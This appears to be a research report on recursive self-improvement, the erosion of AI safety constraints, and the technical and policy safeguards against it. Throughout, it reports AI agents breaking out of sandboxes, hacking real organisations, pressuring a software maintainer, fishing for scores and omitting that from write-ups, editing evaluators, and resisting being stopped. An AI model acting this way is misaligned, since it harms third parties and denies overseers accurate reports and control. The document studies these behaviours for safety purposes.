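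The way agents report their work can also make a problem harder to see. In the Epoch test, both models repeated almost identical training runs to get a better score by chance. Fable 5 described this in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned the extra runs only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

The same habit could defeat a safety test. Suppose a weakened model has a 20 per cent chance of passing by luck on each run. An agent that runs the test ten times and reports the best result will report a pass 89 per cent of the time. It could do this without intending to hide the weakness, since it may treat a failed safety test like any other score to raise.

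### Models that train and check other models

OpenAI has already had one model carry out part of another's training. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that a researcher gave Sol a loosely worded request, and Sol found the training settings, chose the hardware and started the job. In post-training, developers shape a model's skills and behaviour, usually including its refusals. An OpenAI employee later explained that most of the settings already existed from Sol's own post-training. Sol adapted them to a smaller model, which might have taken two senior researchers an extra two weeks. An agent was therefore running a stage of training at which a refusal could be lost, although its work fell well short of designing another model.

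Models are also starting to review code. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change to the codebase. The company estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, so the reviewer can find bugs that skilled engineers miss. But it may share the weaknesses of the model that wrote the code. If two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of harmful changes, only 1 per cent get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but 10 per cent do when they have the same blind spots.

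Anthropic raises the possibility that rare misalignment in today's models could compound as they build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood". A simple model shows what this would take. Let u₀ be the share of harmful changes that today's reviewer misses, and let g be the factor by which that share changes with each generation. After n generations, the reviewer misses

uₙ = u₀ · gⁿ.

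If u₀ is 10 per cent and g is 1.5, the reviewer misses 76 per cent of harmful changes after five generations. If g is 0.8, because each generation is better at finding faults than the last, it misses about 3 per cent. (The formula stops making sense once u reaches 100 per cent.)

Even if no agent wants freedom, g can be above 1. For example, an agent preparing training data for the next reviewer might remove cases in which the reviewer blocked a change and engineers later overruled it, because these look like the reviewer's mistakes. Most are, but a few are sound objections that busy engineers dismissed too quickly. The next reviewer therefore objects a little less often, and it approves a change that cuts the slowest tests, including some that check whether agents still refuse the requests that earlier generations refused. The following generation stops refusing some of those requests, and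 no test detects this. A capable agent might also protect its goals from correction, as some theorists expect, but the failure in this example doesn't require that.

Nobody has measured g for the reviewers that AI companies use, and the closest results are mixed. The coding agents that learned to omit a security precaution kept omitting it through further rounds on clean tasks, which suggests that inherited faults can be hard to remove. AIDE² cheated less after its designers selected versions using hidden data. Anthropic also considers a good outcome possible, in which models are sound and skilled enough to solve alignment problems that people haven't, or wise enough to stop if they can't.

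### Whether capability keeps growing

The evidence for rising capability is strong. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. In June Anthropic wrote that the length of the tasks AI can reliably complete on its own was doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven previously. It is still uncertain whether AI systems will soon drive this growth themselves. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60 per cent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Clark's forecast and OpenAI's target are only weak evidence of what will happen.

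A process can speed up only as much as its slowest parts allow, a principle known in computing as Amdahl's law. If agents make a share p of the work s times faster, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If agents did 80 per cent of AI research ten times faster, the research as a whole would go 3.6 times faster. Even infinitely fast agents would only make it five times faster if people still did the other 20 per cent at the old pace. Anthropic has already found that human code review slows down its work, and OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other obstacles shrink. This limit creates a temptation to cut back on human review, because that is the easiest way to speed up a process that has to wait for it.

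Lost constraints could lead to catastrophe without runaway self-improvement. People could keep making models more capable in the usual way while agents run the training jobs and review the code, and the constraints could erode through the agents' work. Slower growth in capability would give people more time to find the damage.

### Two incidents in July 2026

In two incidents in the summer of 2026, agents exceeded their authority outside a laboratory. In the first, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 in a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was its normal practice at the time, and the model ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general releases. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the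 intended scope and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that no real-world harm resulted.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

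The second incident involved several OpenAI models, chiefly an unreleased research model, during internal security tests with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, the agents bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also set up a message board to exchange tips. Fortune (2026) reports that 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed there were among the hardest 22 per cent, which fits the view that they were looking for any way to complete difficult tasks.

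Neither incident appears to have involved an agent rewriting its own code or retraining itself. The UK investigation concerns how an unchanged model reasoned about its targets, and OpenAI's summary lists unauthorised communication, break-ins and internet access.

The OpenAI case does come close in two ways. Tips on a shared board can change what later agents do, much like the saved memories of a self-evolving agent, although here no developer had provided the memory. Willison also suspects it was crucial that the new model was still in training. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely, so if the agents earned rewards with the help of forbidden tips, training could have made them more inclined to use such tips. Even so, OpenAI's training program would have changed the weights, and the agents would only have influenced the training data.

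The incidents are therefore weak evidence about self-modification, but much better evidence about the limits meant to contain it. Putting the evaluator on another machine won't reliably protect it from an agent that can break out of a test environment.

### Whether people could still correct the result

The last step in the chain has not happened, and people regained control in July. When OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service that ran its training environments, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

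But the correction came late. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool had raised an alert on June 27, and responders traced the activity to agents using the message board. The staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. Perrigo (2026) writes in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that OpenAI's employees didn't know about the break-in for several days.

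It was also narrower than a halt to development. In August OpenAI placed further restrictions on its Astra family of models after early signs of dangerous hacking ability. Within a week, the computing power it allocated to training and experiments with those models fell by another 59 per cent. Other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing power, so the total hardly changed. A company that found a weakened constraint in one model might likewise restrict that model but keep working on related models that had inherited the same fault.

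Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose a scale for how far loss of control has progressed. At level 1, warning signs appear only in research or controlled evaluations. Level 3 requires a consistent pattern across several systems in everyday use, and at level 5 the means of control have failed and corrective measures no longer work. They expect loss of control to emerge gradually, which makes a graded scale sensible. The July incidents, which happened five months after the scale was proposed, are hard to place on it because both began in evaluations but reached real organisations.

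### The dispute over how serious this is

People who regard loss of control as a near-term danger see the July incidents as a warning. Perrigo calls the Hugging Face attack the kind of "warning shot" that safety advocates had long feared. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI wrongly treats the problem as mostly prosaic. OpenAI admits in *Research acceleration* that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely and can't assume that safety work will keep pace. The argument is that if controls fail against today's models, they will fail more badly against models that are more capable, harder to monitor, and responsible for more of the monitoring. The main gap in this argument is the step from breaking rules to escaping correction. The agents in July broke rules, apparently to finish their assigned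 tasks. Scribner reports that researchers who examined the Hugging Face attack also saw signs of agents resisting being stopped or modified when that would interfere with their goals. OpenAI still regained control of them.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI affects society. A model might design a promising drug in a day, but the clinical trials would still take years. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks, and report that expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading agents produced. They regard alignment as only one of many defences, and think the most neglected is resilience,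 meaning society's ability to withstand harm.

Kapoor and colleagues' argument is strongest for the last step, because an AI system that goes wrong has to act in a world full of slow procedures and people who can object. It is weaker for the earlier steps, where agents train and review other agents inside a handful of companies. Human review is the main institutional check there, and the companies have a commercial reason to loosen it. Some harms also bypass slow institutions. A cyberattack, such as the one on Hugging Face, doesn't need anyone's approval. Kapoor and colleagues could fairly answer that this is an argument for resilience, since better-defended targets are harder to attack whether or not the model's constraints hold.

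Others see ordinary engineering failure. Hamiel (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident*, urged fellow security specialists to step back and put the event in perspective. Plenty of evidence supports this reading, and the faults involved are of kinds that engineers know how to fix. UK AISI left the internet connected, and in Anthropic's four cases a misconfiguration connected it. OpenAI's staff saw an alert and let the test continue. The experiments on self-modification also contain many mundane faults, such as a permission check in a file that the agent could edit or a score that ignored safety.

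But better engineering wouldn't fix everything the investigators found. A correctly configured network would have kept Mythos 5 away from real people, but the model would still have been willing to attack them. OpenAI's view has shifted in this direction. It says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the attack mainly as a security issue and later concluded that models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

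Calling something an engineering failure also doesn't indicate much about how bad it could get. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues point to accidents in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, where extensively tested systems behaved in ways that operators couldn't stop in time. Those industries learned from their accidents partly because the investigators didn't depend on the part that had failed. By contrast, an AI model with a weakened constraint may help to design the next model and to write the report on what went wrong.

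How much that matters depends largely on g. Companies could measure it by giving every new reviewing model the same secret set of harmful changes, written and kept by people, and publishing the share that each model missed. If that share held steady or fell over several generations, it would support the view that the problem is a series of repairable faults. If it rose while the models' other scores improved, accidental erosion would be compounding, as Anthropic fears.

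## Technical limits on self-modification

Developers can stop a change that would erode a safety constraint when the agent proposes it, while they test it, when they decide whether to accept it, or after it is running. Shao and colleagues offer a checklist of safeguards for all these stages, which they call necessary but not sufficient. Each safeguard covers only some of the ways a constraint can erode. For example, a rule that stops an agent from deleting a check does not prevent a model from losing its refusals in training.

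### Limited permissions

The simplest safeguard is to make the agent unable to change certain parts of its own system. *ETA* (2026) describes OpenETA, a system for physical tasks such as picking up objects and putting them down. Its model may propose changes to its written skills but can't rewrite its tools, controllers or safety rules. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026) describes a personal assistant that can change only certain named blocks of its prompt, while its weights and code stay fixed.

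Such limits stop an agent from directly deleting a check or adding a folder to its own list of permitted locations. They fail when several permissions that are harmless on their own combine, as they did for the imaginary agent that could edit a training script, train a model and publish it. They also don't protect anything inside the part the agent may edit. If the only instruction to ask before deleting files is in one of the assistant's prompt blocks, an update can still remove it.

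*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* recommends limits on information as well. A system can check where an experience came from before the agent saves it. The agent could then read a web page from an unknown source during a task without turning the page's advice into a rule for later tasks. The check helps less when the harmful lesson comes from the agent's own successful work, as it did for SE-Agent.

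### A sandbox

A sandbox keeps trial runs away from the live system. Shao and colleagues' checklist includes hard limits on processor time, memory, network access and files. If a new version of the agent deletes files without asking while in the sandbox, it deletes only copies.

An agent may break out of its sandbox, as OpenAI's models did in July. An agent can also drop a safety constraint without leaving the sandbox, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent did when it removed the markers that exposed its faked tool calls. The sandbox protects only during the trial, because a change that developers accept then runs outside it with real access.

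### Protecting refusals during training

File permissions can't protect a model's refusals from training, because the refusals are in the same file as everything else the model has learned. Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, tried to hold in place only the part of a model that produces refusals. Their method has three steps:

1. A separate network called a transcoder translates the activity in each layer of the model into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once.
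2. Each feature gets a score for its contribution to refusals. The score is the feature's activity multiplied by how fast the log-probability of refusing rises with that activity. Features with high average scores on harmful requests form the "safety circuit", which contained between 1.2 and 1.8 per cent of all features.
3. During self-training, a penalty discourages changes to the circuit's activity.

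One training step is then

M′ = M + η(∇E − λ∇D)

where M is the model's weights, η is the size of the step, E is what the self-training tries to maximise, D measures how far the circuit's activity has drifted from the original on a set of sample inputs, and λ is the strength of the penalty. The rest of the model can change freely.

To check that they had found the right features, the researchers switched off the circuit in a small Llama model and gave the model 520 harmful requests not used to find the circuit. The model's refusal rate fell from 96.2 to 48.7 per cent. Switching off the same number of random features had no consistent effect.

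They then tested the penalty on models that trained themselves for 500 steps with Absolute-Zero or a similar method called EVOL-RL. Without the penalty, refusal rates fell by about 25 percentage points. The table gives the results for EVOL-RL in its first three rows and for two further tests below them:

| Model and number of steps | Original refusal rate | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
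|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 500 | 99.0% | 69.9% | above 95% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 500 | 98.7% | 75.4% | above 95% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 500 | 96.2% | 72.1% | above 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 500 | not given | 69.9% | 98.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 5,000 | 98.7% | 61.2% | 95.8% |

The penalty barely reduced capability. After 5,000 steps, for instance, the capability score was 45.4 with it and 45.8 without it. An alternative that rewarded safe answers during training preserved less safety and slowed capability gains.

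These are the best results so far for preventing the loss of refusals in self-training, but a strong penalty also made models refuse harmless requests. Liu, Fu and Ho report only that they kept this below 18 per cent. They also give the strength of the penalty as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another. The discrepancy matters to anyone repeating the work, because refusals reached only about 90 per cent at 0.5 when they tested different strengths.

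They also prove that if the drift D is at most ε, the average probability of refusing changes by at most C√ε, where C is a constant. They don't calculate C, so the theorem gives no numerical bound. They also assume that refusals depend mainly on the circuit, but the Llama model still refused nearly half of the harmful requests with its circuit switched off.

The penalty is a line in a training script, so an agent that can edit the script can remove the penalty. It also does not apply to memories, tools or workflows. Because D covers only the sample inputs, the penalty might miss a hidden exception triggered by a phrase that does not appear in them.

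The training method also affects how safely a model responds. In a comparison by Shao and colleagues, a coding model gave safe responses 63.5 per cent of the time after Absolute-Zero's reinforcement learning, but 52.25 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning on the correct solutions from the same process.

### An evaluator that the agent can't edit

An agent that can edit its evaluator can give itself a perfect score. Developers can prevent such edits by keeping the evaluator on a separate system where the agent has no write access. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) adds that whatever proposes an update should not be the only evaluator of that update.

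A locked evaluator can still favor agents that lack a constraint it doesn't measure, such as the bug-fixing agent's deletion check. An agent may also still find the expected answers in old files.

Developers sometimes need to change the evaluator, because a fixed one misses kinds of failure that appear later. This makes old and new scores hard to compare. Suppose the old evaluator rated an agent's first version 90 per cent safe, and the new one rates the fifth version 90 per cent safe too. The agent seems as safe as before, but the old evaluator might have given the fifth version only 80 per cent. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* therefore recommends scoring the same saved versions with both evaluators, to separate changes in the agent from changes in the evaluator.

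### Safety tests after every change

Tests before release provide little evidence about an agent that keeps changing afterwards. *SEABench* (2026) compared self-evolving agents with versions that had not evolved, giving each group 3,435 attempts at difficult tasks. The evolved agents had 1,105 safety failures (32 per cent) and the others had 833 (24 per cent). The benchmark is designed to find situations that cause trouble, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. The evolved agents also completed more tasks in nearly every set-up, so they would have scored better on a test of skill alone.

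Developers can catch both a gradual loss of safety from training and a sudden one from a saved memory if they repeat the safety tests after every change and compare the results with the original version's. More test requests let them detect smaller losses. If a new version refuses all 160 malicious requests in RedCode-Gen, it could still comply with up to 1.85 per cent of such requests, because a model with that rate would refuse all 160 about one time in 20 (0.9815¹⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05). This estimate assumes that the test requests resemble the ones the agent will meet.

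Some harmful updates look identical to harmless ones in an agent's usual tests. *DoppelVet* (2026) compares updates instead of judging each one alone. In a loop of ten generations, the method reduced the share of runs in which safety degraded at any point from 30.39 to 0.43 per cent, and no run ended in a degraded state. The paper introduces both the method and a benchmark for it, so independent tests would be useful.

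Changes that each pass their tests can also be dangerous in combination. For example, one update might let an agent save useful commands in a folder, and another might run everything in that folder at startup. Each is harmless alone, but together they let any command the agent saves run later without approval. Developers therefore have to test the whole agent after every update, including the parts that did not change. Researchers do not yet know which safety properties survive a long sequence of different kinds of updates.

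### Repairing the damage

When a test finds damage, developers can reject the change or try to keep its benefits and repair the harm. Shao and colleagues tried one repair for each part of the agent:

| Part | Repair | Measure | Original level | Without repair | With repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Retraining on 1,000 pairs of answers chosen for safety | Safe responses | higher than 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
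| Memory | A note that memories are for reference only | Attack success rate | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Imported tools | An instruction to check the code and refuse it if unsafe | Refusal rate | none measured | 7.28% | 69.0% |
| Workflow | An instruction to avoid unsafe answers in the last step | Attack success rate | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

None of the repairs restored the original level in the cases where it was known. The note about memories removed 7.5 of the 20 points that memory had added to the attack success rate, and the workflow instruction removed 5.6 of 28.7. The note also reduced the models' rate of unsafe responses to misleading histories, but only from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent. It didn't make the agent less useful, as the agent solved 60 per cent of a set of 50 software issues with or without it.

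The warning about imported tools had by far the largest effect. The figures in the table are for Qwen3-235B. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved about as much, from 2.70 to 68.5 per cent, while the weaker Qwen2.5-72B improved much less. Even in the best result, the agent accepted nearly a third of the malicious projects. The test included only malicious projects, so it doesn't measure how many harmless ones a warned model would reject.

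Shao and colleagues propose scanning each tool that an agent writes for itself, then having a model check the tool again whenever the agent reuses it. The second check is meant to catch sound tools that an agent uses unsafely. They didn't test the proposal.

Three of the four repairs are instructions in a prompt, which a self-evolving agent may later rewrite. The fourth, retraining, used only a small amount of data, and more might have worked better. But it also needed examples chosen by people, which self-training was supposed to make unnecessary.

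### The update gate

An update gate can stop a weakened version from becoming the starting point for later ones, but only if its tests predict how that version will behave afterwards. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how well gates do this.

Their agents traded in a simulated market and kept written instructions for themselves, while the underlying model stayed fixed. After each trading episode, an agent proposed new versions of its instructions. The researchers compared open acceptance with a gate that required an improvement on validation tasks and limited how many of those tasks could get worse. They then tested every version on new episodes that had played no part in the decision:

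| | Open acceptance | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful updates | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Missed improvements | 0% | 16.5% |
| Accepted updates that improved later performance | 9.3% | 29.5% |
| Agreement between validation and later results | 56.9% | 55.8% |

The gate halved the rate of harmful updates, but validation results agreed with later performance only about 56 per cent of the time under either rule. Guessing would be right half the time if every update made performance either better or worse. Lin, Liu and colleagues conclude that the gate provided stability mainly by accepting fewer updates and did not select them more accurately.

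Over many updates, even the lower rate adds up. Suppose an agent goes through 20 updates, and each is harmful with the same probability h, independently of the others. The chance of at least one harmful update is

1 − (1 − h)²⁰.

This probability is 93 per cent when h is 12.4 per cent and still 72 per cent when h is 6.2 per cent. To bring it down to 5 per cent, the gate would need an h of about 0.26 per cent, roughly one twenty-fourth of the 6.2 per cent it achieved. Real updates aren't independent, since each builds on the last. If harmful updates come in clusters, more agents will have none, but the rest will have several.

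"Harm" here means worse trading performance, not the loss of refusals or permission checks, so the study is indirect evidence about safety. It shows that results on a few validation tasks can predict later behaviour poorly, which is probably true of safety tests too.

The missed improvements partly reflect a conflict between stability and learning. In one case, the market's behaviour had changed, and the agent proposed new instructions that did much better on the latest task but worse on average on the three earlier ones. The gate accepted new instructions only if they did worse on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. With four tasks, a single loss was enough for rejection, so the agent was left without instructions that suited the new market.

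Trading rules go out of date, but a rule to ask before deleting files usually doesn't. For constraints of that kind, a gate can reject every change that causes a regression, even though this means missing some improvements. Developers could test skill and safety separately, and set the gate to allow some losses in skill but none in safety.

### Statistical guarantees

Some of a gate's errors are random. Lin, Liu and colleagues ran one set of saved instructions 50 times in the same market conditions. The agent beat the baseline in 43 runs and did worse in seven, so a single trial had a 14 per cent chance of wrongly suggesting that the instructions were worse than the baseline.

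The bug-fixing agent's gate had the same problem when it compared the new version's 17 solved bugs with the old version's 14. Suppose the new version solved four bugs that the old one missed and failed on one that the old one solved. If the two versions were equally good, each of those five differences would be a coin toss, and at least four would favour the new version 19 per cent of the time (6/32).

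*PACE* (2026) replaces such raw comparisons with a test based on betting. In a simple version, the gate starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Each time only one of the two versions solves a task, the gate bets half of its stake, at even odds, that it was the new one. The stake grows by half after a win and halves after a loss. If the new version is no better, these bets make no profit on average, and a result called Ville's inequality gives

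P(the stake ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

A gate that accepts a change when the stake reaches 20 will therefore accept a given useless change at most 5 per cent of the time. This limit holds even if the gate checks the stake after every task and stops as soon as it reaches 20, although stopping early in this way would invalidate most ordinary tests. The bug-fixing agent's four wins and one loss give a stake of 1.5⁴ × 0.5 ≈ 2.5, so the gate would not accept the change without more evidence.

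This limits the error in each decision but not over a whole run. With 20 useless changes, the chance of accepting at least one could still be 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). *SGM* (2025), short for Statistical Gödel Machine, instead divides a fixed error budget among all the changes. If the gate wrongly accepts change k with probability at most αₖ, then

P(any useless change is accepted) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ α.

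One way to divide the budget is to give the kth change αₖ = α / (k(k + 1)), so that the total never exceeds α. With a total of 5 per cent, the first change gets 2.5 per cent and the twentieth gets 0.012 per cent. In the betting test, the stake for the twentieth change would have to reach 8,400, which takes 23 wins in a row. Because each change needs stronger evidence than the one before, a long-running agent may have to stop improving or run many more tests.

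Evidence that statistical gates produce better agents is mixed. *TAME* (2026), which compares such methods, reports that in all 20 settings tested, one called SAGE reached higher final scores than a simple gate that accepts any improvement. But another study in the comparison found that statistical gates didn't beat simple acceptance over whole runs. SAGE also limits how many previously solved tasks a new version may fail, a rule that developers could extend to safety tests.

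The guarantees depend on assumptions that self-modifying agents can easily break. They apply to one specified score, so if that score ignores the deletion check, a gate can accept a change that removes the check, with 95 per cent confidence that the change improves the score. The test tasks must also represent later use, but an accepted change can alter which tasks the agent gets, and an agent that sees its results may learn to exploit the test. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) corrects for some of these effects, but states that although its statistical methods are proven, their combination with an agent that proposes its own changes has not been proved safe.

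Better statistics can't remove every error in deciding which self-modifications to accept. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that in a fully general setting, where proposed programs may refer to the gate that accepts or rejects them, no gate that always reaches a decision can both reject every non-improvement and accept every real improvement. Hiding the gate from the agent doesn't help. A gate can meet both conditions if designers limit the length of each evaluation and the number of proposals, but the guarantee then covers only the score that the evaluation measures.

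### Separate approval for training and deployment

A change that passes a gate has done well on tests, but someone still has to authorise it. A new model needs separate approvals for training and deployment. The first covers whether a job may change the model and which data it may use, and the second covers whether this particular model may replace the old one and for which services.

Requiring approval both to train and to deploy a model blocks the route that Irregular demonstrated with the kelp translator. If training had needed approval, the agent would have had to ask before changing the shared model. Approval to deploy gives a reviewer the chance to find that the new model has memorised customer data, or no longer refuses requests it used to refuse, before it reaches users and other agents.

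Requiring approval for changes doesn't constrain an agent that can approve them itself, as the self-rewriting OpenClaw agent apparently could. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* says that approval of changes to an evaluator or update procedure must stay with an authority that the change can't modify or replace. The approval must also specify an exact version, or the agent could alter the model after the reviewer approves it.

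Human reviewers can check only a limited number of changes. If an agent proposes 100 changes a day and a careful review takes ten minutes, reviewing them all takes nearly 17 hours. Developers can keep this manageable by letting automatic tests approve small, easily reversed changes and reserving human review for changes to shared models, permissions, evaluators and the update procedure itself. Shao and colleagues' checklist likewise requires human review of any attempt to change an agent's basic goals or safety constraints. Dividing reviews this way depends on sorting the changes correctly, and the removal of a deletion check that looks unnecessary could be left to automatic tests.

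### A record of every version

A record of every version lets people discover losses of safety constraints that no single test revealed, although it doesn't prevent any change. They can compare the current agent with the original, see when a check disappeared and trace which later versions inherited the fault. The record is especially useful when agents design other agents.

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* recommends recording where each accepted update came from, the evidence for it, who or what verified it, any change in permissions, and everything later built on it. The record should also distinguish descendants that passed a test from untested ones.

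Rejected changes are worth keeping too, because they show whether the gate favours risky ones. Let rₖ be the measured risk of proposal k, qₖ its weight among the proposals, and pₖ its weight after selection. The effect of selection on risk is

Σ pₖrₖ − Σ qₖrₖ.

Suppose an agent proposes two changes, one that leads to harmful actions in 10 per cent of tests and one that does so in 30 per cent. Weighted equally, they average 20 per cent. If the gate always picks the riskier change because it scores better on skill, selection adds 10 percentage points of risk to that average. If only the accepted change is recorded, nobody could tell that a safer option was available.

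A log is unreliable if the agent can alter it, so Shao and colleagues ask for one that nobody can change afterwards. Even an accurate log may help little if nobody reads it or if the changes are too complex to follow. For a retrained model, investigators also have to run the old and new versions on the same tests.

### Rollback

Rollback replaces a faulty version with an earlier one. It can restore safety constraints lost by any of the routes if someone notices the loss, a good version still exists and the agent can't interfere with the process. The checklist calls for clearly marked safe versions and a restoration procedure that developers have tested in advance.

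Restoring the agent doesn't undo everything it has affected. If a faulty memory has already led to new skills, or its results have gone into another model's training data, those skills and data remain. Rolling back everything that came later would also discard useful improvements. No rollback can undo a password leak or an injury caused by a robot.

Chen and colleagues point out that recovery is harder to demonstrate than an attack, because one success proves that an attack works, but proving recovery requires checking every place where the harmful influence could become active again. Their survey found little evidence on repairing descendants, or on whether a fault returns once the agent starts adapting again.

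*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* describes an experiment that would supply some of it. Researchers would introduce a harmful influence, let the agent adapt, remove the source and test which effects remained. They would then repair the agent, let it adapt further and retest it. The last test matters because a rollback leaves the original pressure in place. If developers restored the bug-fixing agent's deletion check but kept the same scoring script, the agent would probably propose removing the check again.

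## Company policies and laws

Technical safeguards only help if somebody has to use them, and the companies that build the most capable agents still set most of their own requirements. They wrote their policies mainly for models that become dangerously capable, but an agent can change its own limits without unusual skill. The hypothetical maintenance agent, for example, needed only three ordinary permissions to train away its refusals.

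### Three thresholds for automated research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is now at version 3.1, from April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is older, from April 2025, but OpenAI still used it in September 2026 to rate its Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a new version is in preparation. All three companies set a threshold for AI that takes over AI research:

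| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or has doubled the pace of AI progress | "Critical": a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months | AI has substantially sped up progress, or could do the work of any team improving Google's AI at similar cost |
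| What crossing it triggers | Security projects, logging of all critical AI development, published risk reports | A halt to development until the company has defined adequate safeguards | Tighter security, and a written safety case before some uses |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | An unnamed "governance function" |
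| Internal use | Reports on the riskiest internal models | Significant internal agents | High-risk uses, including automated AI research |

These thresholds measure how much research AI can do, so an agent could edit its own permissions and replace the model it runs on while remaining far below all three.

Anthropic's definition of doubled progress is the most exact. If AI improves by a factor of G in an ordinary year, doubling the rate means improving by G² in a year, the equivalent of two ordinary years. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, so G is 9 and doubled progress would be a factor of 81 in a year.

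In July Anthropic clarified that this part of the threshold depends on the total pace of progress, not on how much of it comes from AI. Suppose progress would slow from a factor of 9 a year to a factor of 3 without AI's help, but AI doubles its speed, bringing the yearly factor back to 9 (3 × 3). Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because a steady trend gives less reason to expect runaway growth. That makes sense for a threshold meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, but half of the progress would depend on AI, and the agents doing that work would have many chances to weaken a safety constraint.

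OpenAI's speed test has a different weakness, because it takes months to confirm. In OpenAI's example, a generation of progress would take four weeks, so if the company waited three months to be sure, it would have built three more generations in the meantime. In the earlier illustration, a reviewing model misses 10 per cent of harmful changes and each generation misses 50 per cent more than the one before. At that rate, the share missed would have reached 34 per cent by the end of the three months.

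The other half of OpenAI's threshold, a superhuman research agent, could in principle give an earlier warning. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique posted online, objects that the framework doesn't define such an agent. It also notes that outside evaluators tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement. OpenAI alone therefore judged whether its model had come close to the threshold.

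In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its research threshold at the time. It added that this was becoming harder to establish and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

### What crossing a threshold would change

OpenAI has made the strictest written commitment, which is to stop development until it has specified safeguards good enough for a Critical model. That commitment has not yet been tested for self-improvement, but it has for cybersecurity. In early August, OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking, and its *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on September 1.

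A Critical rating led OpenAI to delay some work and improve security, but not to halt for long. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), many Astra jobs stayed paused until engineers had moved them to more secure systems, and the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. But some Astra training continued under the new controls, and Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports that the company began releasing the model in early September.

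Anthropic's policy separates what the company will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic recommends that any developer past the research threshold make a strong argument that its models have no dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. It doesn't promise to meet that standard alone, because if a careful company stopped, careless ones might continue without it. It will delay development if it has a clear lead over competitors, or if it has strong evidence that all competitors at this level have made such an argument. Otherwise, it may pause but has not promised to.

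Several of Anthropic's plans would help keep safety constraints from eroding. One goal, which it calls "eyes on everything", is to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training data that conflicts with the published principles for Claude. If an agent removed refusal examples from a training list, such a system might detect this. It would have to work well even when the model searching the logs has the same weaknesses as the agent that made the change. The goal is part of a roadmap that Anthropic describes as public goals, "not hard commitments".

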